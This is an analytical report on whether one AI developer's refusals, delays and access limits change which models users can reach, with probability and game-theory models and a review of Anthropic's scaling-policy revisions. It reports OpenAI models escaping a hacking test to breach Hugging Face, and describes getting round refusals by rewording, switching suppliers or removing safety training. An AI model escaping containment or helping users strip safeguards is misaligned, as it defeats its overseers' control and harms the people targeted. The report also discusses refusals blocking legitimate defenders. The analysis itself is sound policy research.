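# How far one AI developer's safety choices determine which models users can reach

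## What decides which AI models a user can reach

Companies that build advanced AI models sometimes make safety choices, which limit what they offer in order to prevent harm. A company may keep a model in-house, delay its release, sell it only to vetted customers, or train it to refuse certain requests. These choices apply only to its own products. Other companies also supply models, some as files that anyone can download, so a person whom one developer turns away may find the same help elsewhere, weaker help, or none. How much one developer's safety choices affect users depends on what other companies offer, how soon and at what price, and on whether users switch.

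In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, had to work around refusals from commercial AI models while investigating an attack. An automated intruder had broken into its systems, and its security staff wanted to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they first sent the material to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards (measures that limit misuse, such as filters, trained refusals, monitoring and identity checks) blocked the requests because the material was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

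A user whose request is refused can try a competing service. Hugging Face probably did, since the disclosure refers to providers in the plural, although Fortune (2026) reported a single unnamed American model. A user can also switch to an older or weaker model. The American developer Anthropic makes this switch the default, moving a conversation to a less capable model when its Claude Fable 5 model flags a message. Users who have turned this off can reword the message or send it to the weaker model manually, according to Anthropic's help page. Hugging Face instead used its own machines to run GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai publishes for anyone to download. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no attacker data left Hugging Face's systems. If GLM-5.2 had also refused, Hugging Face could have used a modified copy of another model or, as a last resort, read the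 log without AI. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face's own site that people had modified to remove refusals.

### The available set

A user's available set is all the models the user can get at a given time, along with what each will do, its price and the effort needed to get it. A supplier is anyone the user can get a model from, whether the developer, a cloud company that hosts the model, or someone who passes on a copy. Economists use the term substitution for a user's move to another product because the first one is refused, withdrawn or more expensive.

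A model's usefulness depends on whether it is good enough for what the user wants done, and more capability does not always help. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that a faster model can beat a more capable one when speed matters most, that a cheap one can win when volume matters most, and that a less capable one does just as well on a simple enough task.

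A model may not do everything it is capable of. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is on general sale, with safeguards that route certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

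Fortune (2026) reported at their launch that both cost $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). GLM-5.2 has no licence fee, but it has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast, and someone has to own or rent the machines that run it. Readers who commented on Hugging Face's disclosure disagreed about whether a small firm could arrange that in an emergency.

Switching suppliers also takes effort. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) observes that a business can build so much of its data and tooling around one model that it depends on a single provider, even in a market with many. Software that routes requests to different models reduces this dependence. A business that already uses several suppliers, a practice economists call multihoming, can move a blocked task to another supplier with almost no effort.

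### Closed models and open weights

Users can reach a closed model only through a service that its developer or a licensed cloud company controls. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's weights, the numbers set in training that turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international group of experts, lists seven degrees of access, from models that no outsider can access to models whose weights, data and code are all free to use. For safeguards, the most important difference among these degrees is whether the developer still controls the weights.

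A request to a closed model goes to computers that the developer or its licensed host controls. One filter can check the request and another can check the answer. The developer can tighten, relax or remove either filter, retrain the model, or close an account, and a change to the service reaches every user at once. Anthropic relied on this when it launched Fable 5. It acknowledged to Fortune that the safeguards might block some harmless requests at first and said it was working on improvements.

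A user who downloads a model's weights can run the model without external filters. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights remain, but they are easy to remove. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, so a company that publishes such models is acknowledging the problem. A developer can release a corrected version, but users need not install it. Keeping a model closed leaves the developer free to release its weights later, but a release cannot be reversed. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that download sites can stop further distribution, but users can still pass existing copies to one another.

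Some safeguards hold up better. If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the model never acquires the knowledge. Tse and colleagues count this among the most durable defences, but note that a user can still supply the missing information later. Many people rent an open-weight model from a hosting company instead of running it themselves, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with these hosts. For those users, an open-weight model behaves much like a closed one. If someone stole a closed model's weights, it would become much like an open one, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

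### Kinds of safety choice

By late 2025, at least 12 AI companies had published or announced frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The responses in these frameworks ranged from restricting access to pausing deployment. The safety choices that affect users fall into five kinds, and each changes a different part of the set of models users can reach.

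When a developer withholds a model, no user can reach it, but this counts as a safety choice only if the developer did it for safety reasons. Five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. One was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release, so its absence from the market was not a safety choice. After the incident, OpenAI encrypted the prototype and closed it to research, which was a safety choice, although no customer noticed any difference.

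Delaying a release changes when users can reach a model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Security partners it had vetted first tried the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai offered wider access through its own service, and finally it released the weights. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, so it is partly Z.ai's own.

A developer that limits access to a model decides which users can reach it. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict their most capable hacking models to users admitted to their programmes, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face after the breach, which gave the company access to more models even though no developer had built a new one.

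Refusals change what a model will do but leave it available, and they affect some users much more than others. According to early Anthropic figures reported by Fortune, at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions run without any handover to the older model. Most customers would never learn that the safeguard exists, but it may block the work a security analyst came to do.

Contract terms forbid certain uses but don't make them harder. They are common even for models that anyone can download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that downloads were shifting from licences that allow any use towards licences with an acceptable-use policy. Kapoor and colleagues consider such restrictions difficult to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. In practice, they reduce the choice of models for companies with legal departments but not for criminals.

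### Whose access?

Whether a refusal looks decisive or pointless depends on whose access is being considered. When Anthropic's customers ask Fable 5 about hacking, they get the older model's answer or none, unless they belong to the Mythos 5 group. But users in general can also go to other suppliers, which in July 2026 included Z.ai, whose model was good enough to analyze a real attack. Lohn notes more generally that a provider's control is limited if users can turn to less scrupulous providers, and adds that even hostile states might agree to refuse some customers, such as terrorists.

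What a determined user can do also depends on their skill at altering or tricking a model. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers. Ordinary users rely on published tricks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can retrain a model on a single machine with public software. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build systems around it, and well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to an AI developer's. Users in lower tiers can benefit from the work of higher ones, because once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and posted the result, an ordinary user can download it.

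That narrows the gap between experts and other users but doesn't close it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and it describes removing a model from hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. It is therefore hard to infer much about ordinary subscribers from a test in which specialists defeat a safeguard in an afternoon, or about specialists from a drop in casual misuse.

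### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what already exists. Kapoor and colleagues proposed the idea as a way to judge open-weight models and measured it relative to closed models or older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps in their method. Two of them, establishing how large the risk already is and how good the existing defences are, come before any examination of the new model. The same reasoning applies to a safety choice, which can remove only the risk that the release would have added.

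The estimated effect of releasing a model depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of attackers attempts 100 intrusions a month. They succeed 5 times with search engines and ordinary tools, 20 times with the best model rivals offer today, 28 times with the best model rivals will offer in six months, and 30 times with the new model. The release then adds 25 successful intrusions a month compared with a world without AI, 10 compared with rivals' models today, and 2 compared with rivals' models in six months.

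If the developer holds the model back for those six months while the gap narrows evenly from 10 intrusions a month to 2, the average gap is 6 and the delay prevents about 36 intrusions. This estimate uses what rivals offer each month as the baseline, which is sensible for a decision one developer makes alone, because its restraint doesn't remove rivals' models. Measured against a world without AI, the figure would be 150, but that baseline is better suited to estimating what all developers together have added. Looking only at the final month would make the effect seem negligible.

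That calculation depends on the catch-up lag, the time between one model reaching a capability and another supplier or class of models offering the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag between the leading closed models and advanced open-weight ones at only several months. The baseline also depends on what other companies do. OpenAI warns in its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that another developer releasing a model without comparable safeguards could raise the baseline risk and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards achieve.

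Marginal reasoning, which judges each release by the risk it adds, can miss how small increases accumulate. If ten developers in turn each release a model that adds 2 intrusions a month, every release looks harmless, but the total rises by 20 a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this kind of accumulation.

### Two opposed claims

Some people argue that restriction by a single developer is futile because a refusal mainly changes which supplier serves the request. On this view, the people with the worst intentions have the most reason to keep looking, so the restriction hurts honest users instead. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, made a similar argument after the Hugging Face breach. He argued in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* that rules restricting legitimate defenders put them at a disadvantage when attackers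 can still get capable models.

The opposite view is that one careful developer makes the difference, because one company often has the most capable model for a time. Substitutes arrive later, work less well or are harder to use, and many people never look for them. Defenders can use the delay to fix the weaknesses the model would have exposed. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, drew a lesson closer to this view from the same breach, telling CNA that American developers should keep their safeguards and decide more carefully who gets which capability.

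One developer's safety choices could easily have a partial effect on which models users can reach. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of competing laboratories. When one laboratory cuts its research to almost nothing, its rivals respond by cutting theirs from 50% of resources to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. These figures depend on the paper's assumptions and concern the pace of research rather than users' access, but they illustrate a partial effect.

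If restriction is futile, most users who lose access to a model should soon find a substitute from another supplier that does the job about as well for little extra money or effort. The diversion ratio, which is the share of users leaving one product who switch to a particular other product, measures part of this. The case for futility would be weaker if many users stayed with their usual service and did without, if rivals refused the same requests, or if the substitute took so much work to use that far fewer people finished the task.

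The claim that a careful developer's safety choices determine which models users can reach needs cases in which a capability stayed unavailable elsewhere for as long as one company held it back. Such a company is a pivotal supplier, meaning that if it refuses, users can't get an equivalent from anyone else. How often that happens depends on how many other companies could supply one. If a rival released an equally capable model within weeks and users moved to it, that would count against the claim.

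By these tests, the Hugging Face case favours the futility claim for a company that has its own engineers and servers and a task that GLM-5.2 can do. It is much weaker evidence about attackers, because the models that broke in were OpenAI's, running inside OpenAI with their refusals reduced for a test, and one of them was a prototype that no outsider could obtain. Before Hugging Face knew this, it wrote in its disclosure that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

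## Theory: the effect of one refusal when there are many suppliers

A probability calculation gives a first estimate of how much one supplier's refusal matters. Suppose several suppliers might each offer some capability, such as help with writing attack code, and each decides independently of the others. Let qⱼ be the chance that supplier j offers it. This chance is near zero if the supplier lacks a good enough model or would refuse.

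A user goes without only if every supplier fails to offer the capability. Because the decisions are independent, the chance of that is the product of the suppliers' separate chances of not offering it. The chance that the user can get the capability from someone is therefore:

availability = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

If supplier i refuses outright, qᵢ becomes zero, and availability falls by:

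qᵢ × the product of (1 − qⱼ) over all the other suppliers

That amount is the chance that supplier i would have offered the capability and nobody else would, which makes i the pivotal supplier.

### Eight suppliers

If eight suppliers each independently have a 10% chance of offering a capability, the chance that at least one offers it is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. A user is more likely than not to find a supplier, even though each one is very likely to refuse. If one supplier is certain to refuse, seven remain and the chance falls to about 52%. If that supplier is instead certain to offer the capability, the chance rises to 100%.

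A firm refusal by one supplier lowers the user's chance of finding a willing supplier by 5 percentage points, while a firm permission raises it by 43. Either decision matters only when the other seven suppliers all refuse, which happens about 48% of the time. Because this supplier was already 90% likely to refuse, a firm refusal changes the outcome in only 10% of those cases, and a firm permission changes it in the other 90%.

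The ratio between the two effects is (1 − q)/q, here nine to one. If each supplier had an even chance of offering the capability, the two effects would be equal, but only 0.4 points each. The large asymmetry therefore arises for capabilities that most suppliers would withhold, which probably include the most dangerous ones. If the permissive supplier publishes its model's weights, the change is also permanent.

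Refusals become more effective as they accumulate:

| Suppliers that refuse outright, out of eight | Availability | Fall caused by the latest refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.0% | – |
| 1 | 52.2% | 4.8 points |
| 2 | 46.9% | 5.3 points |
| 4 | 34.4% | 6.6 points |
| 6 | 19.0% | 8.1 points |
| 7 | 10.0% | 9.0 points |
| 8 | 0% | 10.0 points |

The last supplier to refuse achieves twice as much as the first, because no other supplier is left to take its place. A developer therefore has more reason to refuse if it expects the others to refuse too. One refusal also has less effect when there are more suppliers. If each supplier independently has a 10% chance of supplying a model, one refusal cuts the chance that the model is available from 19% to 10% when there are two suppliers, but only from 87.8% to 86.5% when there are twenty.

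### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a problem that follows from the same arithmetic in groups where any one member can take an action that affects everybody. Even if all the members want the common good, the group will take the action more often than is optimal if each member acts on personal judgement.

Suppose that releasing a model would do more harm than good, and that each of eight developers independently judges this correctly nine times out of ten. The chance that at least one gets it wrong and releases the model is 57%, even if none of them is greedy or careless. A majority vote among the eight would almost never go wrong. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) connects the problem with the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because every other bidder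 valued the item less. Similarly, a developer that releases a model when the others hold back is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger.

The published version of the argument, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes a principle that would discourage members of such a group from acting alone. An AI developer that followed it would treat its competitors' restraint as evidence that its own safety assessment may be wrong. One critique, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, disputes the principle and points out that even its proponents concede that the historical record does not support it.

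That dispute is about whether people who act alone usually do harm. The availability figures don't depend on the answer. If each of eight suppliers refuses a beneficial capability nine times out of ten, it also reaches users 57% of the time. The same calculation applies whatever a developer's intentions, although a developer that wants revenue may have a much higher q than one that makes an honest mistake.

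### Best-shot and weakest-link goods

A distinction the economist Jack Hirshleifer drew in 1983 describes the same situation from the group's perspective. A weakest-link good depends on the smallest contribution. If several landowners each build a section of a flood wall, for example, the lowest section determines how much water gets in. A best-shot good depends on the largest contribution, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success serves everyone.

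A user who wants a capability needs only one willing supplier, so the least restrictive supplier determines how much protection there is against that capability. Access therefore works like a best-shot good, and protection like a weakest-link good. If seven developers build strict safeguards and the eighth builds none, making the seven even stricter does not stop a user who can reach the eighth.

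*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) recounts Hirshleifer's finding that people voluntarily provide considerably more of a weakest-link good than of an ordinary public good. For example, a landowner who leaves a gap in a shared wall can't rely on the neighbours to make up for it. Polborn adds that competition weakens this result, because a developer that lowers its safety standards also gains an advantage over its rivals.

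The comparison with a flood wall is exact only for users who can reach every supplier without effort. A user who stays with one service gets whatever protection that service provides.

### A sole leader

The earlier example of eight equal suppliers poorly describes a market in which one developer is ahead. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of offering a new capability and each of seven followers has only a 1% chance, because hardly any of them can build it yet. The average chance is about 12%, close to the 10% in the earlier example. The chance that the capability is available from at least one supplier is about 91%, and the leader's refusal cuts it to about 7%.

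In this case, the leader's refusal removes 84 points, compared with 5 points for one refusal among equals. A refusal by one of the seven followers would remove about a tenth of a point. Both examples have the same number of companies and roughly the same average willingness to supply, so these two figures are not enough to determine a particular developer's influence. Determining it requires knowing how many others could offer the capability at the time.

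### Decisions that go together

Developers share laws, research findings and training methods, so their decisions are seldom independent. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) assume that if one company's technology is unsafe, its rival's is more likely to be unsafe too. They assume this because most leading language systems are adapted from a few underlying models and can inherit the same flaws.

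Suppose that half the time a test reveals a danger and all eight suppliers refuse, and that the other half of the time each independently has a 20% chance of offering the capability. Each supplier's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one offers it is 42%, compared with 57% if the suppliers always decided independently. One supplier's firm refusal now lowers that chance by only 2 points instead of 5. Shared caution makes the capability harder to get, but it also makes each additional refusal matter less, because when one supplier is willing, at least one other probably is too.

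Suppliers may instead avoid one another's markets. If no two ever offer the same capability, availability rises to 80% and each refusal lowers it by the full 10 percentage points.

None of this shows who influenced whom. If eight developers refuse because a test alarmed all of them, any one of them may not have caused the others' caution. If seven refuse because the eighth did so first, the eighth deserves credit for the whole effect. The list of refusals is the same in both cases. The clauses about rivals in developers' safety frameworks are one place to look for evidence of which case applies.

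### Imperfect substitutes

The calculation so far has treated a substitute as either available or unavailable, which leaves out weaker substitutes and users who never look for one. Suppose a developer withdraws a model that completes a task every time. If each of seven other suppliers has an independent 10% chance of offering a substitute, the chance that at least one exists is 52%. If the substitute completes the task 60% of the time, the user's chance of success falls to 31%. If only two thirds of users look for a substitute, the average success rate across all users falls to 21%.

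The withdrawal therefore removes 48 points if one counts only whether a substitute exists, 69 if one also counts its quality, and 79 if one also counts the users who never switch. The smallest figure fits a determined user with a simple task. The largest is closer for casual users with a difficult task, and in their case a developer can have considerable influence even in a crowded market.

### How long a refusal lasts

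A refusal keeps a capability from users only until another supplier offers an equivalent, so its effect shrinks as the period under study gets longer. Suppose that each of seven rivals has a 10% chance of offering the capability in any three months, independently of the other rivals and of what happened before. The chance that at least one has done so is 52% after three months, when the refusal may still look moderately effective, and 95% after a year, when it may look almost futile.

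The value of the months gained depends on how the danger changes in the meantime. In an example with invented numbers, a model finds and exploits flaws in widely used software, and the software's owners repair it fast enough to halve the number of exposed systems every two months. After five months, about 18% of the systems are still exposed. If monthly harm is proportional to the number of exposed systems, a rival model released then would do about 18% as much total harm as one released immediately.

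If nobody repairs the software during the five-month delay, the delay prevents five months of harm, and the harm then begins at full strength. The people who maintain the software also need to know what to repair. If a developer withholds the model from everyone, including them, nobody may use the extra time.

Uncertainty about the catch-up lag lowers the value of waiting. Suppose there is a 20% chance each month that a rival releases an equivalent, so that the average wait is again five months. Average exposure at release is then about 33%, compared with 18% for a fixed five-month wait. If the rival releases after one month, 71% of systems are still exposed. Unusually long waits can't offset such short ones, because little exposure is left to remove in the later months. Estimates of the lag should therefore include a range as well as an average.

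*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* addresses the same question for loss of control over advanced AI. It defines the value of a month as how much hazard one more month of delay removes. In its calibration, safety researchers learn fast enough to reduce the hazard of all later stages to about 36% of its former level in a year, which implies about 65% after five months. This decline is much slower than in the software illustration and describes an assumed scenario, so neither rate can be used in place of the other.

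A month of delay can even have negative value. The paper separates the danger of using a model of a given capability from the danger of training a stronger one. If all the danger comes from use and stays constant, and safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, slower development means more months of exposure and more total danger. Delay helps when it gives people time to learn before the most dangerous stage, and when that learning reduces the danger by more than the extra months add.

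Some learning may come only from use. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) quotes Geist and Lohn's view that the riskiest period comes immediately after AI enables a new military capability, while errors and misunderstandings are still likely. If only practical experience reduces those errors, postponing the release delays the risky period without shortening it, but the delay could shorten it if testing in the meantime also reduces them. Choi and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by the economist Joshua Gans in which the case for delay depends on how people learn about a harm and whether they can reverse it.

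### When rivals respond

The calculations above assume that other suppliers' behaviour stays fixed. In practice, a rival may hurry to take the customers that a cautious developer gives up, or ease off because it faces less competition from that developer. Economists have recently built several models of such responses, but most concern the pace or safety of development and bear only indirectly on what users can reach.

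In Polborn's model, two or more players each develop their own version of a dangerous technology and choose how loosely to restrict it. Looser restrictions make a player's version stronger in a contest for a prize, but beyond an unknown threshold they cause a catastrophe that hurts everyone. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses.

A player that is stricter than its rivals can loosen its restrictions to match theirs and improve its odds of winning without adding to the risk. All the players therefore end at the same level of restriction, even if some want the prize much more than others. The player that wants it most determines how strict that level can be, since that player is the first to gain by loosening its restrictions below the shared level. Having no restrictions is also always a stable outcome.

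In a numerical example, Polborn assumes that risk rises in proportion to looseness and that the benefit of winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. Under his formula, the probability of catastrophe in the safest outcome that two players can sustain is 6.7% when a stronger technology provides a moderate advantage and 41.7% when it provides a decisive one. With eight players, these probabilities fall to 3.1% and 24.5%, because a small loosening is less likely to beat seven rivals than one.

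This is the strongest form of the claim that restriction is futile, and it follows from the assumption that only the least restrictive player matters. It also depends on players being able to loosen restrictions without investment. Polborn notes that when a more powerful technology requires costly investment, players with much less to gain may choose to remain more cautious than the keenest competitor.

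### Why other models give one developer more influence

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach different conclusions, although Polborn is an author of both papers. They model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

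When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of those resources on speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda's explanation, as reported by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

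The Harris School also reports that if one firm convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off. A policy that the firm can drop as soon as it falls behind might not be convincing enough to have this effect.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* falls between these positions because rivals in its model respond only partly, as described earlier. Each laboratory adds to the shared hazard, so one that slows down removes some danger directly, whereas a player below the top level in Polborn's contest removes none. According to the paper, the rivals' response depends on how the prize works and need not reinforce the first laboratory's restraint.

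The models give different results for the effect of adding competitors, for a related reason. In Polborn's contest, a player that moves ahead of the rest faces the whole added risk of catastrophe, however many rivals it has. The main version of the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* holds the industry's total hazard fixed at a given research share, so as more laboratories join, each accounts for a smaller part of the hazard and has less reason to hold back. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, individual laboratories may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates.

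More competitors can make it easier for a user to find a willing supplier, even if each competitor becomes more careful. The availability formula assumes that suppliers make different decisions. But in Polborn's equilibrium they all impose the same restrictions, so an eighth supplier would not provide anything the first seven refused.

### Who releases first

Choi and colleagues model two firms that can each deploy a product immediately or test it privately for one period first. Private tests give imperfect information, while deployment reveals whether the product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe product afterwards. The firm that deploys first gets a larger share of the market.

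A strong first-mover advantage can push both firms to deploy too early. But if private tests are poor and the two technologies are alike, each firm may instead have a reason to wait and learn from the other's release, and fewer firms may deploy than would maximise their joint profit. A firm that holds a model back may therefore be doing so to learn from a rival's release rather than for safety.

In some cases each firm deploys only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. If one firm could convince its rival that it would wait, both might wait, so a single developer could have a large effect. But if the advantage of going first is strong enough that a firm would want to release early whatever its rival does, the same promise would only leave the market to the rival.

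*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, also describes two firms that choose when to release their models. The models become better and safer with development time, and the first month of extra work reduces harm more than later months do. Competition leads both firms to release earlier than is best for society. A firm with no competitor releases later than either of them because nobody else can release first, so if one of the two withdrew for good, the other would have a reason to take longer. This prediction depends on there being only two firms, because the pressure to release early would remain if a third were close behind.

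### When customers want safety

The race models assume that a developer gives up some of its competitive position for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) considers safety that customers will pay for. It deals with ordinary accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

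One provider supplies a model to several competing firms. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety training, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. The firms add safety training of their own and compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, so a safer model is worth more to them, and the provider recovers part of its investment through the fee.

Each firm adds to the provider's safety training until further training would cost more than it saves. Suppose the firm stops at 100 units, an invented figure. If the provider's work is worth 40 units to the firm, the firm adds 60. If the provider's work is worth 70, the firm adds only 30, and the finished product is no safer. The provider makes the product safer only if its work is worth more than 100. A developer's extra effort can therefore save its customers money without improving safety, even when the developer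 has no rivals.

An appendix adds competing providers, possible new entrants and open-weight models. These give the firms better alternatives if negotiations with the provider fail, so the firms can bargain for lower fees. The amounts that the firms and the provider invest in safety stay the same, because better alternatives change how the two sides divide the gains from using the model but not how much an extra unit of safety training saves. The result requires some obstacle to switching providers, because otherwise providers would undercut one another until they earned nothing.

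Firms that actually adopt an open-weight model may receive less safety training in total, since they no longer benefit from the provider's investment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that if every laboratory published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. Real releases come late and leave out some of the research. The effects differ because openness removes the prize for being first in that paper, while in Tsoy's model it gives customers a cheaper alternative.

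Tsoy assumes that safety training does not make the model less useful and that customers bear the losses from accidents. These assumptions fit a bank that wants its chatbot to stop inventing loan terms, but not a user who wants help breaking into a computer system, because refusals make the model less useful to that user. The user can switch to a supplier that won't refuse, and is more likely to leave if that alternative is better.

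## Company documents: how developers take account of one another

Models of competition between developers rely on assumptions about how each company reacts to its rivals. The companies' safety frameworks are more direct evidence. They list the dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and the safeguards it intends to have ready. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, found that at least six developers compare their own models' risk with that of competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

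### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

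Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception from the start. As Williams and colleagues recount, the 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, the company might lower its own requirements, because the extra risk it caused would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The promise had therefore depended on rivals' behaviour for sixteen months when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

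The rewrite, version 3.0, replaced the general promise with two lists. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, and the other sets out what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), the two lists are nearly the same for models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic says it will keep its existing protections for these models and expects to meet the industry-wide standard too. For AI that can automate AI research, the company promises security projects, comprehensive logs of its internal development and tests of its models' behaviour, but says it cannot guarantee the industry-wide level of safety alone.

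Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem: the total risk depends on many developers. If one of them paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

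The argument also assumes that rivals continue at much the same speed, although in some of the models described earlier they slow down partly in response. It further assumes that the pause lasts long enough for the company to lose its position. A developer keeps its researchers, its existing models and most of its customers if it stops for two months, but may lose them if it stops for two years. The argument is therefore much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a short one.

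### What replaced it

An appendix to the new policy sets out commitments that depend on competitors. The two firmest apply to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if automated research is plausibly doubling the pace of AI progress, or if Anthropic expects that it will.

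If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its overall protection matches or exceeds theirs. Anthropic makes a weaker commitment about individual safeguards. When a competitor adopts a markedly better one that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

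The appendix commits Anthropic to delaying until risk is contained, but only if Anthropic is the sole leader. According to the availability calculation, this is the position in which a refusal has the most effect. Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a lead, and the appendix does not require it to delay when at least one competitor is close behind and careless.

If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high but justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' in its published Risk Report. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument about its marginal contribution plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as the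 chief executive. The Trust is an oversight body that can appoint four of the seven directors.

### Karnofsky and his critics

The revised policy removes a duty to stop development but leaves Anthropic free to do so. After readers asked for clearer wording, Anthropic (2026) stated in version 3.1, released in April, that it can pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. Some coverage made the change sound like a requirement to continue. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one.

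Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, advocated the change. He thinks specific commitments were a mistake and aspirational goals work better, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's text offers some support for this view. The company writes that it found lists of required controls for future models too rigid, and that it cannot yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous. A company that makes a precise promise about a poorly understood risk may have to do the wrong thing to keep it.

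The blogger thezvi's reply concerns the people who relied on Anthropic's promise. He credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its word, but argues that breaking it makes later agreements harder, both among developers and between developers and governments. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic cannot. In a second post, he calls the new policy a plan of action that rests on trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, though it described several of the changes as clarifications.

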